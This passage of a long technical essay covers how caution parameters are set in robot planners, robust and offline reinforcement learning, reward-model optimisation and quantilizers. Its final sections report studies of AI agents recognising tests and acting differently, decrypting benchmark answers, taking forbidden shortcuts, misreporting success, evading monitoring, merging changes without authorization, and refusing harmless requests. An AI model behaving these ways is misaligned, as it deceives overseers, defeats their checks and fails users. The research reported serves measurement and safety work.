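Fan, Otsu and colleagues (2021), in *STEP*, used this step-by-step CVaR in a planner for robots on rough ground. The software combines laser scans into a map and gives each cell a mean cost, based on hazards such as obstacles, steep slopes and slippery ground. Each cell also has a standard deviation σ, which is larger where the sensors have seen little. With an assumed normal distribution, the cell's risk is

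$$\text{mean}+\sigma\,\frac{\varphi\big(\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)\big)}{\alpha},$$

where φ is the normal density. (The STEP papers number tail levels the other way, so their 0.95 is an α of 5%.) A cell with a mean of 0.20 and a σ of 0.15 has a risk of 0.23 at α = 90% and 0.51 at α = 5%. The maps mark anything above 0.5 as risky, so lowering α can turn passable ground into ground to avoid. The software then looks for a path that keeps both the total risk and the distance low.

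In a longer paper also titled *STEP*, Dixit, Fan and colleagues (2023) describe two rules for setting α. The first sets α according to the robot's role in the mission and how its abilities compare with the terrain. Under the second, if the robot is trapped, the software gradually raises α until it finds a way out. Dixit and colleagues call these rules heuristics, and neither derives α from the cost of losing a robot or from a record of failures.

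In 50 simulations on random maps with goals 8 m away, the robot typically took shorter paths when the tail level α was 95%, which is close to using the plain average. At α = 5%, it made long detours over safer ground. The simulations measured path length and the highest risk along the path, not how often the robot succeeded. They also assumed that the robot knew its exact position and followed its plan perfectly.

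Tests in an abandoned Los Angeles subway showed the same effect on real maps. Lowering α closed narrow openings, enlarged obstacles and raised the penalty for crossing unseen ground. In a lava tube in California, a four-legged Spot robot using STEP reached every goal it received and covered 420 m in 24 minutes.

The team later used an extended version in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a US defense research agency's competition for robots that explore underground. Dixit and colleagues report that it planned safe paths through difficult sections of the final course, including a cluttered mock warehouse and a cave opening that a person would have to crawl through. The field runs did not compare success at different values of α, so they don't show which works best. The extended system also had separate recovery routines, such as backing up when the robot tilted too far, which protect the robot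 at any α.

### Robots that freeze in crowds

Extra caution can stop a robot altogether. In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) studied the *freezing robot problem*, in which the software classifies every path through a crowd as unsafe even though a usable one typically exists.

Suppose two people walk toward a robot along a corridor 4 m wide, on opposite sides of the center line and each 1 m from it. Their sideways speeds are uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s. One second ahead, the ranges that contain each person with 95% probability are 82 cm apart. Three seconds ahead, each range extends 1.8 m to either side, and together they fill the corridor. Lowering the probability to 80% does not reopen the gap.

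Designers first tried to shrink these ranges with better models of how each person walks. Trautman (2013) argues in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that better models cannot solve the problem, because a robot can freeze even with perfect predictions of where everyone will go. When people walk shoulder to shoulder, their predicted paths leave no gap. They would often make room for the robot, but the software predicts each path as if the robot were not there. A robot may also take evasive action instead of freezing. In one cafeteria run, a robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

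Trautman's remedy is to predict the paths of the robot and the people together:

$$p(f_{\text{robot}},f_1,\dots,f_n)\ \propto\ \psi(f_{\text{robot}},f_1,\dots,f_n)\;p(f_{\text{robot}})\prod_i p(f_i).$$

Each $p(f)$ describes how one person, or the robot, would move alone. The factor ψ is small when any two paths in a combination come too close, so combinations in which a person steps aside and the robot passes become likely. The robot follows its own path from such a combination.

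He tested this in 488 runs in a Caltech dining hall at peak hours, with crowd densities of up to nearly one person per square meter. The best cooperative planner performed about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner without the cooperation model behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best cooperative one. A simpler planner that only reacted to nearby obstacles was inadequate above 0.55 people per square meter. Overhead cameras tracked the diners, which gave the robot a better view of the crowd than its own sensors would have.

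The cooperation model finds a path by assuming that people will make room. Someone looking at a phone may not, so the designer still needs a margin for people who don't respond. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) avoids some of these encounters by predicting where the robot would freeze and steering it around that zone. In challenging scenarios, this reduced freezing by more than 80% compared with earlier methods. Crowds can also hide the landmarks that a robot uses to locate itself (*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds*, 2018). The robot then becomes less certain of its position and needs wider margins, although the crowd leaves less room for them.

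### Margins from past errors

Newer planners set their margins from recorded prediction errors. Long and colleagues (2026) list conformal planners, which calibrate forecasts of how people or vehicles will move, and distributionally robust planners, which use Wasserstein balls. A conformal planner can keep the robot outside a disc around each predicted position, with the disc's radius based on past errors.

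The trip's limit also affects how much data the designer needs. If the software plans 20 steps ahead and is permitted 5% miscoverage, splitting that evenly allows 0.25% per step, which requires at least 399 recorded cases. The designer can instead score each case by its largest error over all 20 steps. One threshold then covers the whole path, and 19 cases are enough. Errors usually grow with time, so the designer should first divide each error by the typical error at that step. Otherwise, the near discs will be as wide as the far ones.

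Long and colleagues compare how the two methods add caution when the sample is small. The conformal method moves to a higher-ranked error, while the Wasserstein method adds a fixed distance. Suppose the 95th smallest of 99 errors is 0.6 m, but the 98th is 1.5 m because a few pedestrians turned suddenly. A conformal planner that needs 95% confidence in its coverage must use 1.5 m. A Wasserstein planner with a radius that adds 0.2 m would use 0.8 m. Long and colleagues found this pattern in tests that included predicting the paths of road traffic. The smaller margin is useful in a crowd only if the designer can justify the 0.2 m.

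Both methods can fail once the robot starts using its new margins, because the errors were recorded while people were reacting to its old behavior. If the robot now keeps farther away or hesitates more, people will react differently, and the old cases will no longer be exchangeable with the new ones.

### Adjusting the margin during a run

A robot can respond to such changes by updating its margin $s$ after each prediction. A simple rule, related to a method called adaptive conformal inference, is

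$$s_{t+1}=s_t+\eta\,(\text{miss}_t-m),$$

where $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise, $m$ is the permitted miss rate and η is the step size. With $m$ = 5% and η = 10 cm, each miss widens the margin by 9.5 cm and each success narrows it by 0.5 cm. The margin holds steady when one prediction in 20 misses.

The rule works for any sequence of errors, exchangeable or not. Adding up $T$ updates shows that the total change in the margin is η times the number of misses in excess of $mT$. If no error can exceed $B$, the margin cannot rise much above $B$, because misses stop there and it starts to shrink. With a starting margin between zero and $B$, it follows that

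$$\text{average miss rate}\ \le\ m+\frac{B+\eta}{\eta\,T}.$$

For a $B$ of 2 m and 1,000 predictions, the bound is 7.1%. A robot that makes ten predictions a second makes 1,000 in 100 seconds.

This bound applies only to the average, so the misses may cluster at the most dangerous moments, such as when a crowd suddenly changes direction. The rule also depends on misses for feedback, which is acceptable if a miss means that a person several meters away left the predicted disc, but not if it means a collision.

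STEP's recovery rule works in the opposite direction, letting the robot take more risk when it is stuck. If a designer combined the two rules, a run of bad predictions in a crowd could widen the margins until the robot froze. The recovery rule would then narrow them while the predictions were still bad. Such a robot would need a minimum margin that neither rule can change.

### Stated and achieved rates on real robots

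*Learning Risk-aware Costmaps for Traversability in Challenging Environments* (2021) checked STEP's normal distribution of terrain costs against data from a Spot robot that walked about 4.3 km in six environments. If the distribution were right, 90% of the costs would fall below its predicted 90% level, and likewise for other levels. At most levels, the actual share did not match the predicted one. A neural network trained to predict the levels directly came close to the correct shares on held-out data from the same environments. The network did worse in a limestone cave with jagged rocks and narrow passages when trained only on data from the other five environments.

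These shares are based on the software's own terrain costs, not on accidents, so even a perfect match would not show how often the robot falls. During data collection, Spot tripped and fell over a row of cinder blocks 15 to 20 cm high, an obstacle it can usually cross.

Measuring the accident rate directly takes many trips. Confirming a 1% limit takes 299 trips without a failure, as with the grid operator's hours, and the 0.0001% limit in the aircraft example would take about 3 million. Trautman divided his 488 runs among several planners. Even if one planner had completed them all safely, that would have shown only that its failure rate was below about 0.6%. For much lower limits, designers have to rely on a model of the errors, and the normal model in STEP did not match the Spot data.

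## Settings that make AI agents more or less cautious

An agent trained by *reinforcement learning* learns a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, from the rewards that followed earlier actions. Its developers choose numbers that govern how far the agent relies on what it has learned, and these numbers are size parameters too. Several of them limit the ratio between how often the agent takes an action and how often a trusted source took it.

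### A radius around every transition

Researchers usually model the agent's task as a *Markov decision process*. In each state the agent picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a next state with some probability. In the robust version, the developer surrounds the estimated transition probabilities with an ambiguity set $\mathcal P$ and looks for the policy

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P}\ \mathbb E_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

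where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A larger radius gives a more cautious policy. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, sets as an exercise the proof that the coverage guarantee for ambiguity sets carries over to this problem.

For a general uncertainty set, calculating the worst case of even one policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for every problem. Researchers therefore often assume *rectangularity*, which means the transitions out of each state can take their worst values regardless of the other states. This makes the problem tractable, but it also allows every state to be at its worst at once, much as Soyster's method does with feeders.

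A small radius has a large effect over many steps. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step and the discount factor γ is 0.99, so its discounted total is 100 if nothing goes wrong. A total-variation radius of 1% allows 1% of the probability at each step to move to a state in which the agent never earns anything again. The worst-case total is then 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50. At a radius of 10%, it is about 9.

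The radii that do best in experiments are nevertheless much larger. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) compared radii of 20%, 40% and 60% on a pole-balancing task with altered forces and pole lengths, and recommends 40% to 60%, where the gains leveled off. In *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026), agents trained without a radius averaged a return of 0.037 when the transitions shifted. Training with a radius of 0.1 raised the average to 0.214, and a radius of 0.2 raised it to 0.254. Gains diminished beyond that.

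Sampling error is too small to justify a radius of 40%. With 1,000 records of an action that has two possible outcomes, the estimated probability is usually within 3 percentage points of the truth. The rest of the radius allows for changed conditions, and its best size depends on which changes the researchers chose to simulate. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tuning procedure that starts at a radius of 0.01 and raises it until performance under normal conditions collapses. The researchers then tightened a second setting, which limits how far the agent relies on its model in unfamiliar situations, and repeated the process until robustness stopped improving. This is practical in a simulator, where a collapse does no harm.

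### A penalty on actions with little data

In *offline* reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from existing records, because trial and error would be expensive or dangerous. It estimates the total future reward, $Q$, of each action and favors the action with the highest estimate. Estimates are least reliable for actions that rarely appear in the records, so the agent suffers from the optimizer's curse. Errors also accumulate, because each estimate depends partly on estimates for later steps.

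Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty with weight $w$ to the usual fitting error:

$$w\,\Big(\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}[Q]-\mathbb E_{a\sim\text{data}}[Q]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{\text{data}}\big[(Q-\text{target})^2\big].$$

The target is the recorded reward plus the estimated value of what follows. The penalty lowers the values of actions that the new policy favors and raises those of actions common in the records. For a single decision, minimizing the sum gives

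$$Q(a)=\bar r(a)-w\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(a)}-1\right),$$

where $\bar r(a)$ is the average recorded reward. Averaged over the new policy, the amount subtracted is $w$ times the Pearson chi-square divergence between the new policy and the recorded behavior.

Suppose that 99 of 100 records show a standard action earning 10 on average, and one shows a new action earning 15. With no penalty, the agent always takes the new action. With a penalty weight $w$ of 0.1, it takes the new action 26% of the time, and with a $w$ of 1, it does so 3.5% of the time. The weight has the same units as the reward, so if the developer counts rewards in cents instead of euros, $w$ must be 100 times as large to have the same effect.

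Kumar and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty weight $w$ makes the estimated value of the policy a lower bound on its true value, with high probability. The necessary weight shrinks as records accumulate, but it depends on constants that a developer rarely knows. In their experiments, they let the software adjust the weight for simulated robots and fixed it by hand for video games. The penalty helped most when the records mixed good and bad behavior. On records that combined random and expert walking, the agent scored 91, while the best earlier method scored 2.7.

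By 2026, other methods had overtaken conservative Q-learning on the standard tests. In *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Kim and Oh report a total score over 15 locomotion datasets of 1,010 for conservative Q-learning and 1,252 for their own version. Their version uses longer stretches of recorded behavior, which keeps the estimates close to that behavior and allows a smaller $w$. They also found that the original method is very sensitive to $w$, and that a larger $w$ leads to a sharper drop in performance when the agent starts to learn from live experience. *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, with a related penalty, a weight of 5 clearly did worse than 0.5 or 1 on two running tasks but made little difference on a navigation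 task.

Some methods instead train several models of the environment and subtract a multiple of their disagreement from the predicted reward:

$$\hat R(s,a)=\text{average prediction}-\eta\cdot\text{standard deviation of the predictions}.$$

The multiple η works like the number of standard errors that a robust planner subtracts when comparing contracts. *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods that learn such models. On every dataset outside locomotion, all three ranked sixth or lower among ten methods and did not beat plain imitation of the records. No method did consistently well on all nine datasets.

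Jackson and colleagues also object to how researchers choose these settings. In many papers, researchers tuned them extensively by running trained agents in the real test environment, often without documenting how many times. A hospital or factory that uses offline learning because trials are dangerous cannot tune its penalty that way. Jackson and colleagues propose reporting performance for each number of permitted trials. A few trials can mislead, because some mediocre agents occasionally get the highest score.

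### A limit on divergence from a reference model

Developers of language models often train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers people prefer, and then train the language model to produce answers with high predicted rewards. The reward model is an imperfect proxy for people's preferences. To keep the language model from exploiting its errors, developers limit how far the new policy π may move from a reference model $\pi_0$:

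$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_\pi[\hat r]\quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\le K.$$

Here $\hat r$ is the predicted reward and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is relative entropy. The limit $K$ is the radius of the ball within which the agent can choose its policy, so a larger $K$ makes the agent less cautious. In robust optimization, a larger radius leads to more caution because the ball contains the possible worst cases.

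Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as $K$ grows. Human judgments are expensive, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for people and labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on these labels and optimized language models against them, all from the GPT-3 generation. The predicted reward kept rising, but the gold reward rose at first and then fell. With $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ and constants $a$ and $b$ that differ by method, the gold reward followed

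$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)\qquad\text{or}\qquad R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

The first curve is for *best-of-n* sampling, which keeps whichever of $n$ answers the reward model scores highest, and the second is for reinforcement learning. The first peaks at $d=a/2b$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. Larger reward models produced higher peaks.

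Two findings by Gao and colleagues make it harder to choose $K$. Reinforcement learning uses far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a limit that suits one method does not suit the other. A penalty on divergence, a common substitute for a fixed limit, had the same effect on gold reward as stopping training early, although they warn that this may depend on their training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second curve also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model.

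Neither study explains how $K$ should depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a rule from a simplified model in which the true rewards of answers are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. If the data contain $M$ comparisons and a fraction $p$ of all answers suits a given prompt, the average gain is at most

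$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

They therefore recommend a limit $K$ close to $\log(pM)$. A smaller $K$ gives up possible improvement, and a larger one risks exploiting the reward model's errors. If $p$ is 1%, increasing the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the second term from 2.6 to 8.7 and the largest possible gain by 84%. A developer can only guess $p$, but a tenfold error in the guess changes the recommended $K$ by only 2.3.

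In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the best achievable gold reward grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, as the rule predicts. For the smallest reward model, $\log M$ fitted about equally well, so the evidence for sharply diminishing returns from more data is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers, and left human preferences and policy training to future work.

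Both the rule and the experiments concern average quality. A divergence limit controls rare disasters poorly, because it averages over everything the model does. If the reference model takes some harmful action once in a million cases, a policy with a divergence of 10 could take it 76% of the time. Best-of-60,000 sampling also has a divergence of about 10, but it can raise the probability to at most 6%, because no answer can become more than 60,000 times as likely.

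### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed limiting that ratio directly. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent that pursues its task of winning money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. Taylor's *quantilizer* starts from a trusted distribution $\pi_0$ over actions, such as those of human traders. It ranks the actions by estimated usefulness and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, in proportion to their trusted probabilities. At $q = 1$ the agent only imitates the trusted distribution, and lowering $q$ makes it optimize more strongly and less cautiously.

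No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as under the trusted distribution. For any harm $h(a)\ge 0$, therefore,

$$\mathbb E_{\text{quantilizer}}[h]\ \le\ \frac1q\,\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[h].$$

If one in a million actions by human traders causes a crash, at most one in 10,000 actions by a quantilizer with a $q$ of 1% will cause one. This bound holds no matter how wrong the usefulness estimates are.

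The dual form of CVaR has the same cap on probabilities, with α in place of $q$, so no ranking of the actions can make expected harm exceed the CVaR of harm at tail level $q$ under the trusted distribution. Suppose that ten equally likely actions cause the ten losses used earlier to illustrate CVaR, which range from 1 to 60 thousand euros and average 12 thousand. A quantilizer with a $q$ of 20% picks one of two actions at random. At worst, these are the two most harmful actions, and the expected loss is 40 thousand euros, compared with the 60 thousand that the simpler bound allows.

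A developer who knows the trusted distribution's expected harm can set $q$ to that harm divided by the harm they are willing to accept. But confirming a rate as low as one crash in a million actions would take records of millions of crash-free actions. The bound on harm also weakens when the agent chooses repeatedly. With ten choices at a $q$ of 10%, a harmful sequence can become ten billion times as likely as under the trusted distribution. A developer can avoid this by ranking whole plans instead of single steps, but that requires a trusted distribution over whole plans. And if the trusted source does the task well only once in a million attempts, a $q$ small enough to select those attempts leaves almost no protection.

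### Taking the worst plausible world-model

The quantilizer needs a trusted source of actions. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, 2020) instead defines an idealized agent that updates its belief in each of a list of world-models as evidence arrives. The agent selects the most probable models until their combined probability reaches β, then chooses the policy whose worst value across those models is highest. A larger β includes more models and makes the agent more cautious.

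Suppose that four models disagree about whether an action would cause harm.

| World-model | Share of belief | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9% | 1% |
| C | 0.9% | 20% |
| D | 0.1% | 100% |

If the agent averaged over its beliefs, it would put the chance of harm at 0.46%. With a β of 95%, it considers models A and B and plans for a 1% chance. At 99.5% it plans for a 20% chance, and at 99.95% it plans for certain harm. A developer who adjusts β slightly may therefore see no change in the agent's behavior or a very large one.

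Cohen and Hutter prove that, under assumptions about the list of models, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause a kind of event that has not happened before. Such an agent would explore too little to learn, so it may hand decisions to a human mentor. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor and asks less and less often. The agent is a mathematical ideal, and the proof does not give developers a value of β for a practical system.

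*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, uses similar reasoning to check another agent's actions before the agent takes them. In Bayesian updating, if the true theory $i^*$ starts with probability $P(i^*)$, the chance that its probability ever falls below $\delta P(i^*)$ is at most $\delta$. A checker can therefore keep every theory whose current probability is above that level. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory always remains in this set, so the true chance of harm is never higher than the largest chance that any theory in the set predicts.

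The paper also gives a weaker bound that needs no cut-off. With the same probability,

$$P(\text{harm})\ \le\ \max_i\ \frac{P(i\mid\text{data})\,P(\text{harm}\mid i)}{\delta\,P(i^*)}.$$

If the true theory started with a probability of 1% and δ is 5%, the cut-off is 0.05%. Model D in the table is above it, so the checker must treat the action as certain to cause harm. The weaker bound comes to 360%, which rules out nothing. It could certify a risk below 1% only if any model that predicts certain harm had a probability below one in 200,000.

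An agent becomes less cautious as data accumulate, because false theories lose probability. But nobody knows $P(i^*)$, the initial probability of the true theory, so the developer has to assume a value. A longer list of theories is more likely to include the true one, but it leaves less initial probability for each. With a million equally likely theories, the cut-off falls to one in 20 million, so even a very improbable theory can block an action. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) cites the bound as part of a broader proposal for a "Scientist AI", intended as a safer alternative to agents.

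### Asking for help below a confidence threshold

An agent can also respond to doubt by asking a person. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask. Suppose someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and the counter has a metal bowl and a plastic one on it. The method has four steps.

1. A language model lists four possible actions, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
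2. The language model gives a probability to each option.
3. The software keeps every option whose probability is above a threshold, which it has set from past cases with known correct answers.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person to choose.

The size parameter is the permitted failure rate. Lowering it lowers the threshold for keeping an option, so more options remain and the robot asks for help more often. With 400 calibration cases, Ren and colleagues had to calibrate for about 89% success to guarantee 85% success for 99% of the calibration sets they might have drawn. For tasks with several steps, they gave each calibration case a single score, the lowest confidence assigned to any of its correct steps.

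| Task | Target | Correct plan | Task completed | Robot asked for help | Completed without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food on a table | 75% | 76% | 74% | in 92% of trials | 38% |
| Fetching and disposing of items in a kitchen | 85% | 87% | 76% | in 67% of trials | 51% |

Planning met its targets on both tasks, but in the kitchen the robot's completion rate was 9 percentage points below the target. The guarantee covers only the choice of plan. It assumes that the robot can carry out the plan, that the person answers correctly, and that new tasks resemble the calibration cases.

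The guarantee still holds with a poor language model, but the robot needs help more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced Google's PaLM 2 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which tended to favor the last two options whatever they were, planning success was still 87%, but the share of cases that needed help rose from 67% to 86%. Both models are now several generations old. A better model should need less help for the same target, so a developer can judge a model by how often it asks for help.

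Many agents have no calibrated threshold. Some switch to a more conservative policy, such as imitating the recorded behavior, when their uncertainty is high. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes these rules as typically heuristic and without guarantees.

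## Whether these methods carry over to AI agents

A developer can change the numbers that control an agent's caution in seconds, but still has to decide what they should be. One proposal is to borrow the procedure used for grids, banks and robots:

1. In those fields, planners set caution by measuring past errors and pricing failure.
2. AI agents also make errors that developers can measure, at a cost they can estimate.
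3. Developers can therefore set an agent's caution in the same way.

The first premise is only half true. Grid operators and banks measure errors carefully, but few of them calculate what a failure would cost. Britain's reliability standard includes the cost of a shortage, while Europe's grid operators chose their percentiles without calculating it. The habit of measuring errors and checking forecasts against later events is most of what could carry over to AI agents.

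The conclusion also depends on five conditions. Errors in tests must resemble errors in real use, and copies of one agent must not all fail together. The agent must not seek out mistakes in the estimate of its own harm. Someone has to record and price the harm, and the agent needs a safe action to fall back on.

### Tests and real use

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in 136 groups of four closely related versions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The same models averaged 85.8% on a stricter score, which requires four correct answers to each of the four versions. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries but 29.4 points behind on the stricter score. A developer who tests one attempt at one wording would miss most of that difference.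 The scores don't estimate everyday failure rates, because the researchers kept only questions that had made some model fail.

Models can also recognize that they are in a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6, when asked afterward, identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being in a test without prompting only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5, so a developer who counted such mentions would have concluded that awareness was falling. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found internal signals that distinguish tests from ordinary use in all six open models they studied, although at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of that distinction. They also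 cite an outside evaluator that declined to assess one advanced model because it mentioned being in a test so often.

The resulting bias can make a model look safer or less safe than it is. In the robot-control tests of *SayDo* (2026), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning showed suspicion of a test and in 39% of the others, so those tests would make the model look too safe. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found the opposite bias in all six OpenAI models it studied, which did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions.

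The wording of a test also affects its results. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, found that outright refusals across 37 open models fell by 5.8 percentage points when a request was framed as hypothetical. A developer therefore can't correct test results by one fixed factor. Developers also don't always publish enough for others to attempt a correction. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic linked the model's recognition of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, but gave little or no estimate of how that recognition changed the model's behavior.

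Real use provides better calibration data. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations up to a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Across three releases and 20 kinds of misbehavior, their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. Their worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, a form of cheating. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate after release was 35.2. If the developer had multiplied the forecast by five for safety, the result would have been 8.5, and the model would still have passed a limit of 10 per 100,000.

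Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulation and the real system. Without them, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. But these forecasts covered single chat replies. Agents are harder to simulate because the files and websites they work on change, so forecasts about them probably need a larger allowance for error. With the method in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, the developer would not have to choose a single error size, but would still have to decide whether the range should end at a factor of 5 or 21.

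### Copies that fail together

A reserve of 24.3 MW was enough for 100 feeders because independent errors mostly cancel out. A company that runs 1,000 copies of one model can't rely on that cancellation. In tests by Kelly and colleagues, GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on one try, and the chance of at least one correct answer in four tries was only 97.9%. If the errors had been independent, four tries would have almost guaranteed a correct answer. Models from different developers also shared weaknesses, and 15 of the 18 failed the same version of one spatial question.

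Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, estimate how many independent forecasters $N$ copies are worth. If the errors of any two copies have correlation ρ, the number is

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}.$$

They measured a correlation of 0.70 among copies of a small 2024 model. By this formula, ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and 1,000 copies would still be worth about 1.4. The correlation was lower, at 0.40, across four different small models. However, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of larger models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make similar mistakes, and that this affects the use of one model to judge another. A second model that checks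 an agent's work may therefore miss the same failures as the agent.

Redundancy still helps when AI agents write the software, but less than it would if the versions failed independently. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI agents write a missile-defense program many times and ran the 48 versions that passed an initial screening on a million test cases. A majority vote among three versions cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but the average would have been below one if the versions had failed independently. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) studied 224 programming problems and found that voting among five versions raised reliability from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain expected from independent failures. Because the versions'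 failures are not independent, a developer who uses voting has to measure the combined failure rate rather than calculate it from the separate ones.

### Agents that search for mistakes

An agent that optimizes against a harm estimate may end up choosing the plans for which that estimate is too low, whereas demand on a feeder does not depend on flaws in the operator's forecast. Banks using VaR had a similar incentive to choose positions whose risk it underestimated. Suppose a checker wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000. An agent that submits a single harmful plan has a 0.1% chance of approval. If it keeps submitting new versions, and the checker's errors on them are independent, it has a 63% chance of getting at least one through in 1,000 attempts. Limiting it to ten attempts reduces that chance to about 1%. The checker's error rate on ordinary plans is therefore a poor guide to how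 well it protects against an agent that can keep trying.

There is some evidence that capable models behave this way. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognized a web-search test and decrypted the answers. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs in an environment built to elicit it, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line lowered the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it tentative. Neither example shows an agent probing a safety checker for gaps, but both suggest that a capable model's error rate can depend on the information it has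 about the test.

### Recording and pricing the harm

A grid operator can measure how much demand it failed to supply, but an AI agent's harm is easier to miss because the agent can complete a task and still do damage. EconoTimes' *ShellBench Finds AI Agents Passed Tasks While Breaking Safety Rules* reports on a test of 12 models in simulated workplace tasks. Of 26,151 runs that otherwise met the correctness requirements, 2,589 (about 10%) had safety failures, which a company would have missed if it recorded only whether tasks succeeded.

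Researchers can find enough such failures in real use to estimate how often they occur. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of them and severely evaded monitoring in about 2%, or about 170 cases of each. Some agents merged changes without authorization or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work.

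An AI agent's failures are harder to price than an outage. A company can estimate what an hour of downtime costs, but a false report of success does harm only when someone later relies on it. Outsiders also have trouble checking the figures because, as OpenAI notes, AI companies usually cannot share private conversations with independent researchers.

### The cost of refusing

Too much reserve mainly costs a grid operator money, but too much caution in an AI agent can cause other problems. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database can leave it unusable, and one that refuses a harmless request fails the person who made it. Kelly and colleagues used only harmless tasks, so every refusal had a downside and no benefit.

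| Model | Runs refused | Strict score | Strict score if refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.9% | 49.7% | 54.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.6% | 63.0% | 67.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.6% | 73.7% | 76.2% |

The refusals were concentrated in a few groups of questions (4.4% of the groups for Opus 5.5), so most users would rarely see one, while some would see them repeatedly. The Google and OpenAI models refused nothing, so a model can do these tasks without such refusals. But the test contained no harmful requests, so it doesn't show that those models better balance refusing harmful requests against answering harmless ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and makes fewer unnecessary refusals, so a better model can reduce both kinds of error at once.

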